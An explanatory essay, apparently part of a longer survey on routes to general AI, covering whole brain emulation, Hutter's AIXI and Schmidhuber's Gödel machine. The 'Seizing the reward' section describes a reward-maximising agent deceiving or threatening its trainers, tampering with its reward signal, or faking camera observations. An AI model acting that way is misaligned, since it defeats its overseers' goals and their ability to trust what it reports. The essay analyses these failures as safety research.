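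He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they are conditional on success with a smaller animal. Given his margins, the first human emulation could come anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. His cost figures are also hard to reconcile, since he puts the whole human emulation at tens of billions of dollars but the wiring diagram alone at about $100 billion. The $100 billion figure assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, so those prices may have to fall considerably for the lower estimate to hold. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. One of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 assessment, so this is not independent confirmation.

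Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some steps, such as proofreading, but doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process. Dozens of steps depend on earlier ones, and chemistry determines how long it takes to preserve, swell and stain tissue. Researchers could buy more microscopes and work on many pieces at once, but they would still want to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain.

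None of these estimates covers copying a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals into a generic brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical member of the species from one that keeps an individual's memories and skills.

### Running the model

Schons estimates that emulating one human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), compared with about 20 for a mouse brain. It would need one to three million gigabytes of memory and roughly 10¹⁹ operations per second. His figures for a single neuron imply less than a tenth of that processing, so the estimate is loose, but it matches the 2008 figure for level 4 once the slip in that figure is corrected. The expected bottleneck is now data transfer, because processors can do the arithmetic quickly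 enough but spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran 120 times slower than a brain. They had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but it is very weak evidence about how close anyone is to emulating a human brain, because nobody could set the parameters from measurements.

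### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Two European projects had already tried to simulate brains before the data existed. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, using an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, began in 2013 with plans to spend roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. It ended up spending about €600 million.

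In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds of others added their names. They objected to the way the project was run and to its narrow approach. Its leaders had just narrowed it further by dropping much of the research on cognition from the core programme. Many neuroscientists also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain, because nobody knew enough about the parts. In 2015 mediators largely agreed with the critics, and the project replaced its three-person executive committee, which included Markram.

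The same year, the Blue Brain team published the best-known scientific result of this work, a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex. The team had measured only a small sample of the cells and connections, and filled in the rest using general rules about where neurons' branches meet. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it had no behaviour to test. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It left a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared platform of data and software, and two kinds of brain-inspired computer. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

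Markram's defenders could say that building a model reveals which measurements are missing, and the present plans for emulation rely on the same idea. But researchers now propose to start with animals whose whole nervous systems they can map, and whose neural activity they can largely record. An emulation of a fish larva would cost around $100 million, and if it failed, researchers could see fairly clearly where the model went wrong. A model of a piece of cortex with mostly inferred wiring can fail for so many reasons that it is hard to learn much from the failure.

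### Why a copied brain might be safer

Some people would accept the long wait for emulation because they think it's a safer way to reach AGI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), whose argument Eth summarises, Nick Bostrom compared AI designed from scratch, brain-inspired AI and whole brain emulation. He considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous because it would be messier than a designed system, and therefore harder to align with chosen values, and would lack the compassion that comes with a complete human brain. He seemed to prefer designed AI to emulation. Designed AI will eventually be more powerful, he argued, so people will have to survive its arrival in any case, and developing emulation first would add a second dangerous transition.

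Eth would rather have emulation first, mainly because nobody knows how to specify values such as fairness in a form a machine can use, and an emulated person would already have them. Small copying errors might be harmless, since brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists also know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. An emulation that turned out badly would at first be only about as capable as a person, and Eth expects the brain's messy design to slow any attempt at self-improvement. He also thinks that good and capable emulated researchers would handle the second transition better than ordinary people could. He draws the argument as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as a system becomes more like a brain and then rises steeply as it approaches a complete copy. The curve is based on his judgement rather than data.

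Most of these advantages depend on faithfully copying a well-chosen person, but the first emulations will probably be generic. A generic brain might have a normal human capacity for sympathy, but it would have no childhood or life history, and human values depend on those too. Nobody could compare it with an original person or vouch for it after knowing it for years.

Emulation should also be easier to see coming. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it has a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of the distance left. Outsiders can count the neurons in a connectome and see whether a fish emulation works before anyone attempts a mouse. But maps are the easiest part to count, and learning may well be the last part to work. If so, a human emulation could go from a model that cannot form memories to a mind that can take up new work, with very little change in the published figures. The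 "91%" accuracy claimed for the fly, for example, is a single number from which outsiders can learn little about what has been copied.

### Altered and accelerated people

Even if the copy is good, whoever holds the file can edit it, duplicate it or restore an earlier version if the emulation refuses to work. Eth acknowledges that every modification risks changing an emulation's values. He expects the first people copied to be more ethical than average, because the public will argue about who should be chosen. But he also discusses Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), in which companies copy whichever workers make the most profit, and admits that market selection would probably be the stronger force. Hanson thinks the market would select careful, law-abiding workers, but competition could also push firms to neglect safety.

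A copy's values can change even if nobody alters it on purpose. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all affect how people feel and learn. An emulation with slightly wrong learning chemistry may act like the original for an hour but become a different person over a year. Detecting this would require a long test, which would take a lot of computing.

Speed is important to Eth's case because faster emulated researchers would have more time to solve the safety problem. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, and sometimes a million times faster. Even the lower speed would be hard to reach with hardware like today's. At level 5, the 2008 roadmap allows for 10,000 steps per second of brain time, which leaves a tenth of a microsecond per step at 1,000 times human speed. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a message between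 processors in a data centre usually takes longer. This is not a hard limit, because simpler neuron models need fewer steps and purpose-built hardware could keep more of the communication local. But emulations running at that speed would think too fast for ordinary people to supervise.

### Brain-inspired AI may come first

*The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) proposes building AGI by borrowing the brain's overall design, because neuroscience is not ready for full simulation. Researchers first draw a diagram of how information flows between groups of similar neurons. They then propose a computation for each group that fits the anatomy, and programmers replace each group with software, often a machine learning system. For example, the dopamine signal in the basal ganglia becomes an error signal that shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. A programmer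 can use the diagram without knowing much neuroscience. The result is brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom considered the most dangerous kind.

The argument that emulation research does more harm than good builds on this. Research produces partial results first, and these can help AI developers even if they aren't enough to copy a person. Suppose researchers discover how neurons in the cortex change as they learn, but are still decades away from an emulation with human emotions. AI companies could use the discovery immediately. On this view, the research makes the world more dangerous until it succeeds completely, and AI developers will probably use the partial results before then.

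One reply is that mapping the brain is much less risky than discovering its learning rules. This is plausible, since a wiring diagram shows connections but not how they change. But the reply is a better defense of mapping projects than of emulation, because an emulation that never learns is of little use as AGI, so researchers will have to discover the rules eventually. Keeping the discovery secret would be hard, because the work needs many laboratories and specialists, and people change jobs.

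AI has also advanced very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience, which suggests that a bit more brain research won't speed it up much. Someone who believes the research is harmful can answer that neuroscience hasn't had much to offer yet. Past experience can't settle this, because the argument is about discoveries that nobody has made. But there is evidence that people in the field want brain research to contribute to AI. The Allen Institute lists AI systems based on the functions of the human brain among the possible benefits of emulation, and the Human Brain Project built brain-inspired computers.

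Eth's answer is to speed up tools that help with copying the brain more than with understanding it. He argues that nanoscale probes should help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, because emulation needs fine detail and brain-inspired AI needs general principles. He concedes that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI overtake designed AI. But he expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together, which makes a small boost more likely to change which comes first. His argument depends heavily on that expectation, and the gap could be large. Yamakawa is trying to build brain-inspired AI from coarse knowledge that largely exists already, while the first human emulation may be seventy years away.

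When modellers lack the data to model part of the brain, they can substitute an artificial network and train it until the whole system performs well. Because this training rewards only performance, the network may not work the way the missing part does. The more gaps they fill like this, the less reason there is to assume that the emulation will have human values.

### The cost of an emulated worker

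Suppose that emulating one person at normal speed takes 20,000 GPUs and that each rents for $2 an hour. An hour of that person's thinking then costs $40,000, about 200 times the price of a specialist who charges $200. Emulation compares even less favorably with other AI. If a language model needs 16 GPUs, the same hardware could run 1,250 copies, each serving several users at once. Hardware will get cheaper, with a 200-fold fall in price taking about 15 years on the slower of the two trends in the 2008 roadmap, but purpose-built AI will get cheaper at the same time.

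Developers could also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, which might greatly reduce the cost. But a network that learns only from the emulation's outputs, like the language model trained on a diary, is likely to fail in new situations, where safety matters most.

An emulation could not compete on price, so its value would have to come from being human. Researchers might study it to learn how human values work, or put an emulation of a trusted person in charge of systems too fast for anyone else to follow. But living people can already answer questions about their values at far lower cost, and an emulation running at roughly human speed is no better than a living person at supervising fast machines.

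### How long a pause would have to last

Metaculus forecasts AGI in about 2033, some fifteen years before Schons's optimistic date for human emulation. If both dates are roughly right, every serious developer of other kinds of AGI would have to stop for about fifteen years for emulation to come first, or for much longer if Schons's wider margins are right. The same dates weaken the argument that emulation research is harmful, because brain-inspired AI adds little danger if a designed AGI already exists.

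Supporters might hope for such a pause and fund emulation now so that it is ready sooner. A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose that a pause starts today and has a constant risk h of collapsing each year. Emulation would normally arrive after T years, and extra funding brings it forward by Δ years. The funding decides the outcome only if the pause collapses during those Δ years, and the probability of that is

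P = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT)

If T is 22 years, which matches Schons's date of the late 2040s, and the funding saves two years, P peaks at 3.5%, when h is a little under 5%. P falls to 0.6% if h is 20%, because the pause will probably collapse long before emulation is ready, and to 1.6% if h is 1%, because the pause will probably last long enough without the funding. These figures still have to be multiplied by the chance that governments and companies agree to a pause. If the funding saved ten years, the maximum would be about 22%, but Schons's account of the slow laboratory work gives little reason to expect money alone to save that much time.

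## AIXI: theorems about an ideal general agent

Some researchers who start with theory define the best possible general agent, then look for practical approximations. Wang and Goertzel, in the *Introduction* to a book on the theory of AGI, describe this as approaching the problem "from above". The best-known result is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) begins by supposing that computing power is unlimited, and points out that AI would still not be trivial. An unlimited computer could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but nobody could write the equivalent program for driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as the precise statement they lack.

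### Weighting programs by length

An agent in an unknown world has to predict what will happen next. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to do this, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 3-bit program gets 1/8, and each extra bit halves the weight. The method therefore favours simple hypotheses without ruling out complicated ones.

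The probability of seeing some data x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. As data arrive, the predictor drops the programs that got something wrong and rescales the weights of the rest. Suppose the data are the binary digits of π. A fairly short program computes them and survives every check while its rivals fail, so the predictor soon gives the correct next digit a probability close to 1.

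A program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff's method uses a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer given a suitable translation program. The choice of universal computer matters little for prediction, because switching to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, but it matters much more for an agent that acts.

### The formula, with an example

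AIXI takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses its action by this formula:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| aₜ | The action at step t |
| oₜ, rₜ | The observation and the reward that follow it |
| m | The last step the agent cares about |
| Σ(oₜrₜ) | Add up over everything the environment might send back at step t |
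| max(aₘ) | Assume that the agent will take the best action at step m, given what it has seen by then |
| argmax(aₜ) | Pick the action now that makes the whole expression largest |
| rₜ + … + rₘ | Total reward from now until the end |
| q | A program that might be the environment: it reads actions and outputs observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |

The last sum covers only programs q that satisfy U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the universal computer. Given the agent's actions from the first step to the last, such a program outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent has already received, followed by those in the future under consideration. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing to the sum, so learning needs no separate rule.

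Suppose that the agent faces two levers and that only three programs are possible:

| Program | Length | Weight | Lever A pays | Lever B pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₁ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 5 | 0 |
| q₂ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 5 | 10 |
| q₃ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 5 |

A trainer pulls lever A once and it pays 5, which eliminates q₃. The weight of q₁ is four times that of q₂, so the agent now gives q₁ a probability of 80% and q₂ 20%. With n pulls left, staying with A earns 5n for certain. Trying B reveals which program is right. If it is q₁, the agent gets nothing on that pull and then returns to A for 5(n − 1). If it is q₂, the agent stays with B and earns 10n. The expected total from trying B is

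0.8 × 5(n − 1) + 0.2 × 10n = 6n − 4

With three pulls left, trying B is worth 14 and staying with A is worth 15, so the agent stays with A. With ten pulls left, trying B is worth 56 and staying with A is worth 50, so the agent tries B even though it will probably get nothing from it. AIXI doesn't need curiosity programmed in, because it already explores whenever the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward given up to get it.

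### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest results are about prediction. Let μ be the true environment and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof that the squared differences between the probabilities AIXI predicts and the true ones, summed over any number of steps, have an expected total of at most K(μ) × ln 2. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693. An error of 0.1 or more in a probability adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average the agent makes fewer than 70,000 such errors, however long it runs.

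The theorem requires the environment to be computable, meaning that some program could generate its behaviour, including its probabilities if it is random. Most physicists would probably accept this assumption. A more serious limitation is that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it doesn't take. For example, an agent that always pulls lever A can become certain about what A does while remaining wrong about lever B for ever.

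For this reason, good prediction does not guarantee good behaviour. Hutter illustrates this with two worlds. In one, an agent whose first action is 1 gets the maximum reward for ever, and an agent whose first action is 0 gets nothing. In the other, the effects are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it has to make the irreversible choice before it has any evidence. He also describes a world where only one action is correct, like a safe with one code. If the code is 40 bits long, any agent may need about a trillion attempts, even though a description of the safe is barely longer than the code. A forecaster of a fixed sequence doesn't face such traps, because a wrong forecast doesn't change what comes next.

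AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. This follows almost directly from its definition. Hutter also proved a more useful result about Bayesian agents designed for a narrower class of environments. If some policy (a rule for choosing actions) can approach the best possible average reward in every environment in the class, the Bayesian agent does so too. The result covers, for example, repeated games and many environments in which the agent can recover from any mistake.

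Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in a much stronger sense, but in 2003 he acknowledged that this still needed proof. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) identified the main difficulty as defining optimality rather than proving it, since nobody had found a definition for agents that was strong enough to be interesting and that some agent could satisfy.

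AIXI does satisfy one definition of optimality, Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this is trivial, because every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy's action at a point where the two differ and punishes every other action. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

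### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and the sum covers all computable environments. A chess machine scores low because chess is one environment among infinitely many. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so its score is no independent evidence that it is intelligent.

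The measure allows for degrees of intelligence and doesn't mention human beings, so it is useful for discussing machines far more intelligent than people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it informally in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, to place human-level AGI and superintelligence on one scale with AIXI at the upper end. They add that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the method for training a language model, or else be given the model's training data first. A specialised method may still beat AIXI on any particular set of tests.

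But the weights are as open to dispute as the equal 10% weights in the ten-ability definition of AGI. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Running a hospital takes a very long description, so it counts for practically nothing. Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the measure to tasks of human interest, but doing so strictly would invalidate many of the guarantees. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because it depends on K, which is uncomputable.

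### Why nobody can run it

AIXI has to determine which programs produce its observations. Some programs run for a very long time before they output anything, and others run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell them apart. A computer can keep running more programs for longer and add the weight of each new match, but it cannot determine how much weight is still missing.

Hutter's answer was AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps for each action. It works as follows:

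1. Generate every possible proof up to a chosen length. Keep each program for which one of them proves that the program never overestimates the reward its choices will bring.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits, and interrupt any that takes longer than t steps.
3. At each turn, run all the remaining programs. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
4. Take the action with the highest claim.

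Without the proofs, a bad program could win every vote by promising an enormous reward. With them, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits, judged by the rewards that programs can justify. Hutter concedes that a program might act very well without a short proof that its estimates are honest, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a program. (The Gödel machine, a related design, searches for proofs about changes to its own code.)

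Computing each action takes time of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 40,000 years for one action, even if each program took a single operation. The search for proofs adds even more time than this, because the proofs are normally much longer than the programs. Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large and thinks a direct implementation is possible only for toy problems, if at all.

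Veness and colleagues gave up the guarantee and replaced the two parts of AIXI that require heavy computation, planning and learning. Planning is hard to compute because the possible futures multiply with each step. With 4 actions and 16 possible responses, looking ahead ten steps means comparing about 10¹⁸ futures. Their agent instead samples futures, concentrating on actions that have looked promising so far. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, was already successful in game-playing programs. For learning, the agent replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The context tree weighting method averages over these models efficiently and still favours the simple ones.

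They tested the agent on a variety of problems with random outcomes and hidden information, without telling it the rules. They described the results as encouraging and called the agent the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that other experiments agreed with the theory, as far as small-scale experiments can. These results show that the formula can lead to a working program, but they are weak evidence that the program would scale, because the prediction theorem guarantees good predictions only if the set of models contains a good model of the environment. A set small enough to compute with will lack one for most of the real world.

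### A bad reference machine

The most damaging objection is that AIXI depends on the choice of universal computer. Hutter had presented it as a theory without adjustable parameters, but this choice is a parameter, and he and Jan Leike later showed that a bad choice can ruin the agent.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which favors a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows a certain routine but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else. The routine can be any computable one, such as always pulling lever A. This world has a very short description on some universal computers, so it starts with a high weight. Leike and Hutter give it a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of worlds ε/2, where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the routine, both make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The probability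 that leaving the routine is safe stays at ε/(1 + ε).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from leaving the routine, and it stays as long as it expects more than ε from staying. If ε is 0.1, it will stay in a routine that earns 0.11 even when another would earn 1, because it expects at most 0.091 from leaving. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent reasons perfectly but from a belief it never tests.

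The measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of universal computer. An AIXI designed for one universal computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another supplies the weights, and any computable policy, however poor, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the computer is chosen to favor it.

Defenders can point out that such computers are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter see no prospect of one. Another option is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This eventually overcomes the dogma, but it is dangerous in a world where some mistakes are permanent, because sooner or later the agent will try one of them.

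Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from relevant sources and training an approximate predictor on it, so that experience has more influence than the choice of computer. This seems to me the most practical reply, since the data would include what happened to others who left the routine. But the agent's quality then depends on the data, and little about it follows from the theorems.

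### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two computers that exchange messages but cannot read or change each other's memory. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts on. It can damage its own processor or run out of power, and people can copy or reprogram it. AIXI cannot represent this properly because it considers only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so no environment it considers contains AIXI. For the same reason, it has no correct model of a world that contains another AIXI.

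Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. It gets no second chance to learn from the mistake, so he concludes that such a robot needs built-in reflexes, as animals do. This is sensible engineering, but designers would then be adding by hand what the ideal agent was supposed to work out for itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* repairs the theory at a more fundamental level. Genewein and colleagues describe it as extending the theory to agents that are part of their environment, so that these agents can reason about worlds containing other universal agents. This removes a contradiction from the theory, but it does not specify which parts of a particular machine need protection.

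### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximises the reward signal, even when the signal departs from what its trainers intended. If people give the reward for good work, the agent can earn it that way, but it can also get it by deceiving or threatening them. Hutter raised this problem in 2003 and thought it would apply to any intelligence superior to ours. He added that if no people are involved and the reward serves the agent's survival, AIXI might tamper with the signal directly. He expected it to avoid doing so, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering would probably harm its long-term survival.

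The comparison is not very reassuring, because by Hutter's argument the agent refrains from tampering with its reward signal only when tampering would reduce its long-run reward. An agent that could secure both the signal and its own power supply would have no such reason to refrain, since the formula has no term for what the trainers actually want.

One repair is to change what the agent maximises. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations, and does not require the environment to send rewards. An optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make very little difference to the value. A function that equals 1 if the agent never breaks a vase and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because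 breaking a vase after a billion years still changes the value from 1 to 0.

This gives the designer many more goals to choose from, but someone still has to specify the right one. The function also depends on observations, which a capable agent could falsify. A machine that values seeing a clean room on its camera could either clean the room or put a photograph of a clean one in front of the lens.

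### What builders have gained

Theorists are still extending AIXI. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) applies it to quantum information. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib want to compare AIXI with other designs in a common mathematical language (*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026). Neither is likely to matter soon to someone building a system.

Training a language model to predict text rewards it for finding regularities that compress the text, and Solomonoff's method is the ideal limit of compression. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that one could in principle train a large network all the way towards this limit, and work from 2023 and 2026 showing that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They interpret training on a large part of the internet as producing a rough universal predictor, to which developers then add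 planning, much as AIXI combines prediction with search. They take this as some support for the view that current methods can make much progress towards general intelligence, but grant that the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

This carries a little less weight because Hutter and Legg co-wrote the report. It also explains a success after the fact. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of modern AI and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. But engine builders can compare their own measurements with the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows, while nobody can compute the corresponding number for AIXI.

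Its negative results have been more useful. They show that even with perfect reasoning and unlimited computers, an agent can get stuck in a belief it never tests, or gain more from controlling its reward than from doing its work. Builders of ordinary learning systems have to deal with both problems. The theory also took only a few mathematicians and hardly any computers to develop, and its central hope was precise enough for Leike and Hutter to refute. But after a quarter of a century, it has not produced a design for a general agent that anyone could build.

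## The Gödel machine: self-improvement only after a proof

AIXItl has a fixed method of searching for proofs, so it can never speed up its own search. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that can rewrite almost any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself.

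### How it works

The initial software has two parts, which run at the same time. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that the designers provide:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next |
| The machine's own code | What each bit of the memory contains at the start |
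| Environment | Which kinds of world are possible |
| Rewards and costs | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Goal | Make the expected total reward as large as possible |
| Mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |

A machine that contains a full description of itself may sound circular, but a program can print its own code, so the description is possible. The usual goal is to maximise

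u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where E means the expected value, r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. Time spent on proofs counts as a cost, because the machine could have used it to earn rewards. Designers can choose a different goal, such as the best worst case, as long as they can state it formally.

A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software and tries to prove something about it. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording what part of the memory contains, so they cannot slip in an invalid step.
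2. The machine checks whether the latest theorem has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁), where "switch" means running the replacement.
3. If it does, and there is still time before t₁, the machine hands control to the replacement.
4. The replacement may change everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a hungry agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 in the evening, when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may quickly prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. So it rewrites its plan to go out now and works out the details later.

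### What the optimality theorem leaves out

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would make it 10% faster, but another hour of searching would find one that makes it twice as fast, and adopting the first would rule out the second. If the second rewrite is worth the wait, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now, because the value of not switching includes everything the search might still find. The same reasoning applies to later rewrites. The machine can change its goal only if the change is better according to its present goal.

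The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. For the rewrites to work in practice, the axioms also have to be true, which consistency doesn't guarantee. If one axiom is that the memory never fails, the machine might prove that it should delete its backups. Schmidhuber suggests using probabilities for unreliable hardware, but those probabilities have to be right too.

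The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites even with unlimited time. With limited time it will miss many more. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that falls steeply as the program gets longer. If there are 64 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 64²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second might need 40 billion years to give that program a single step. The machine could later prove that a better searcher is worth having, but it has to find the first proof with the original searcher. Designers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, but Schmidhuber left open which ones to add.

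Schmidhuber argued that these limits should not worry anyone, because people cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's value exists. But engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but not proved, so a machine that requires proof cannot use most of the ways software gets better.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

A different difficulty would remain even if proofs were easy to find. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

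if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. This is surprising, because the statement seems to say no more than that T's proofs are reliable. Let P be 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1, in which case it isn't consistent.

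Now imagine an agent that controls the gates of a dam and chooses a setting only if T proves that the setting is safe. It wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, but with a faster processor and better weather data. It can't predict which settings the successor will choose, since otherwise it would not need the successor. It reasons like this, where S(b) means "setting b is safe":

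1. The successor will choose b only if T proves S(b).
2. So if the successor chooses b, □S(b) is true.
3. Therefore S(b) is true.

The last step needs □S(b) → S(b), and by Löb's theorem T can prove this implication only for settings it can already prove safe. The first agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every setting the successor might choose is safe, because it cannot rely on the general fact that the successor is as careful as itself.

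This also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the resulting rewrites are good, and the machine can't prove in general that its own proofs are right. Rewrites of the part that acts in the world avoid this problem if their value doesn't depend on future proofs.

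### Partial repairs

One way out is to build a weaker successor. Adding to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true gives a stronger theory, T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T, but that successor cannot trust another agent that uses T. An agent that starts ten levels above T can have ten generations of successors, each with weaker axioms than the last, before the process stops.

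*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, analysed the problem in detail. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which will in turn approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One uses an infinite series of theories, each of which can be used to prove that the next is trustworthy. The countdown then never reaches the end, but the successor's theory is still weaker than its maker's. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and most of their results concerned agents that reason with certainties rather than probabilities.

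Real agents rarely need certainty. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that its proofs are reliable, but it doesn't prevent an agent from being 99.9% confident that they are. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But he did not show that such agents would trust their successors, and they also lacked a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner would have to give every provable theorem a probability of 1 from the start.

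Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner sets the prices and changes them as it thinks. It counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on how much it can lose could make unlimited profits from it. For example, if the reasoner kept pricing true statements of some easily recognised kind at 60 cents, a trader could profit without limit by buying them, so a logical inductor has to correct the price.

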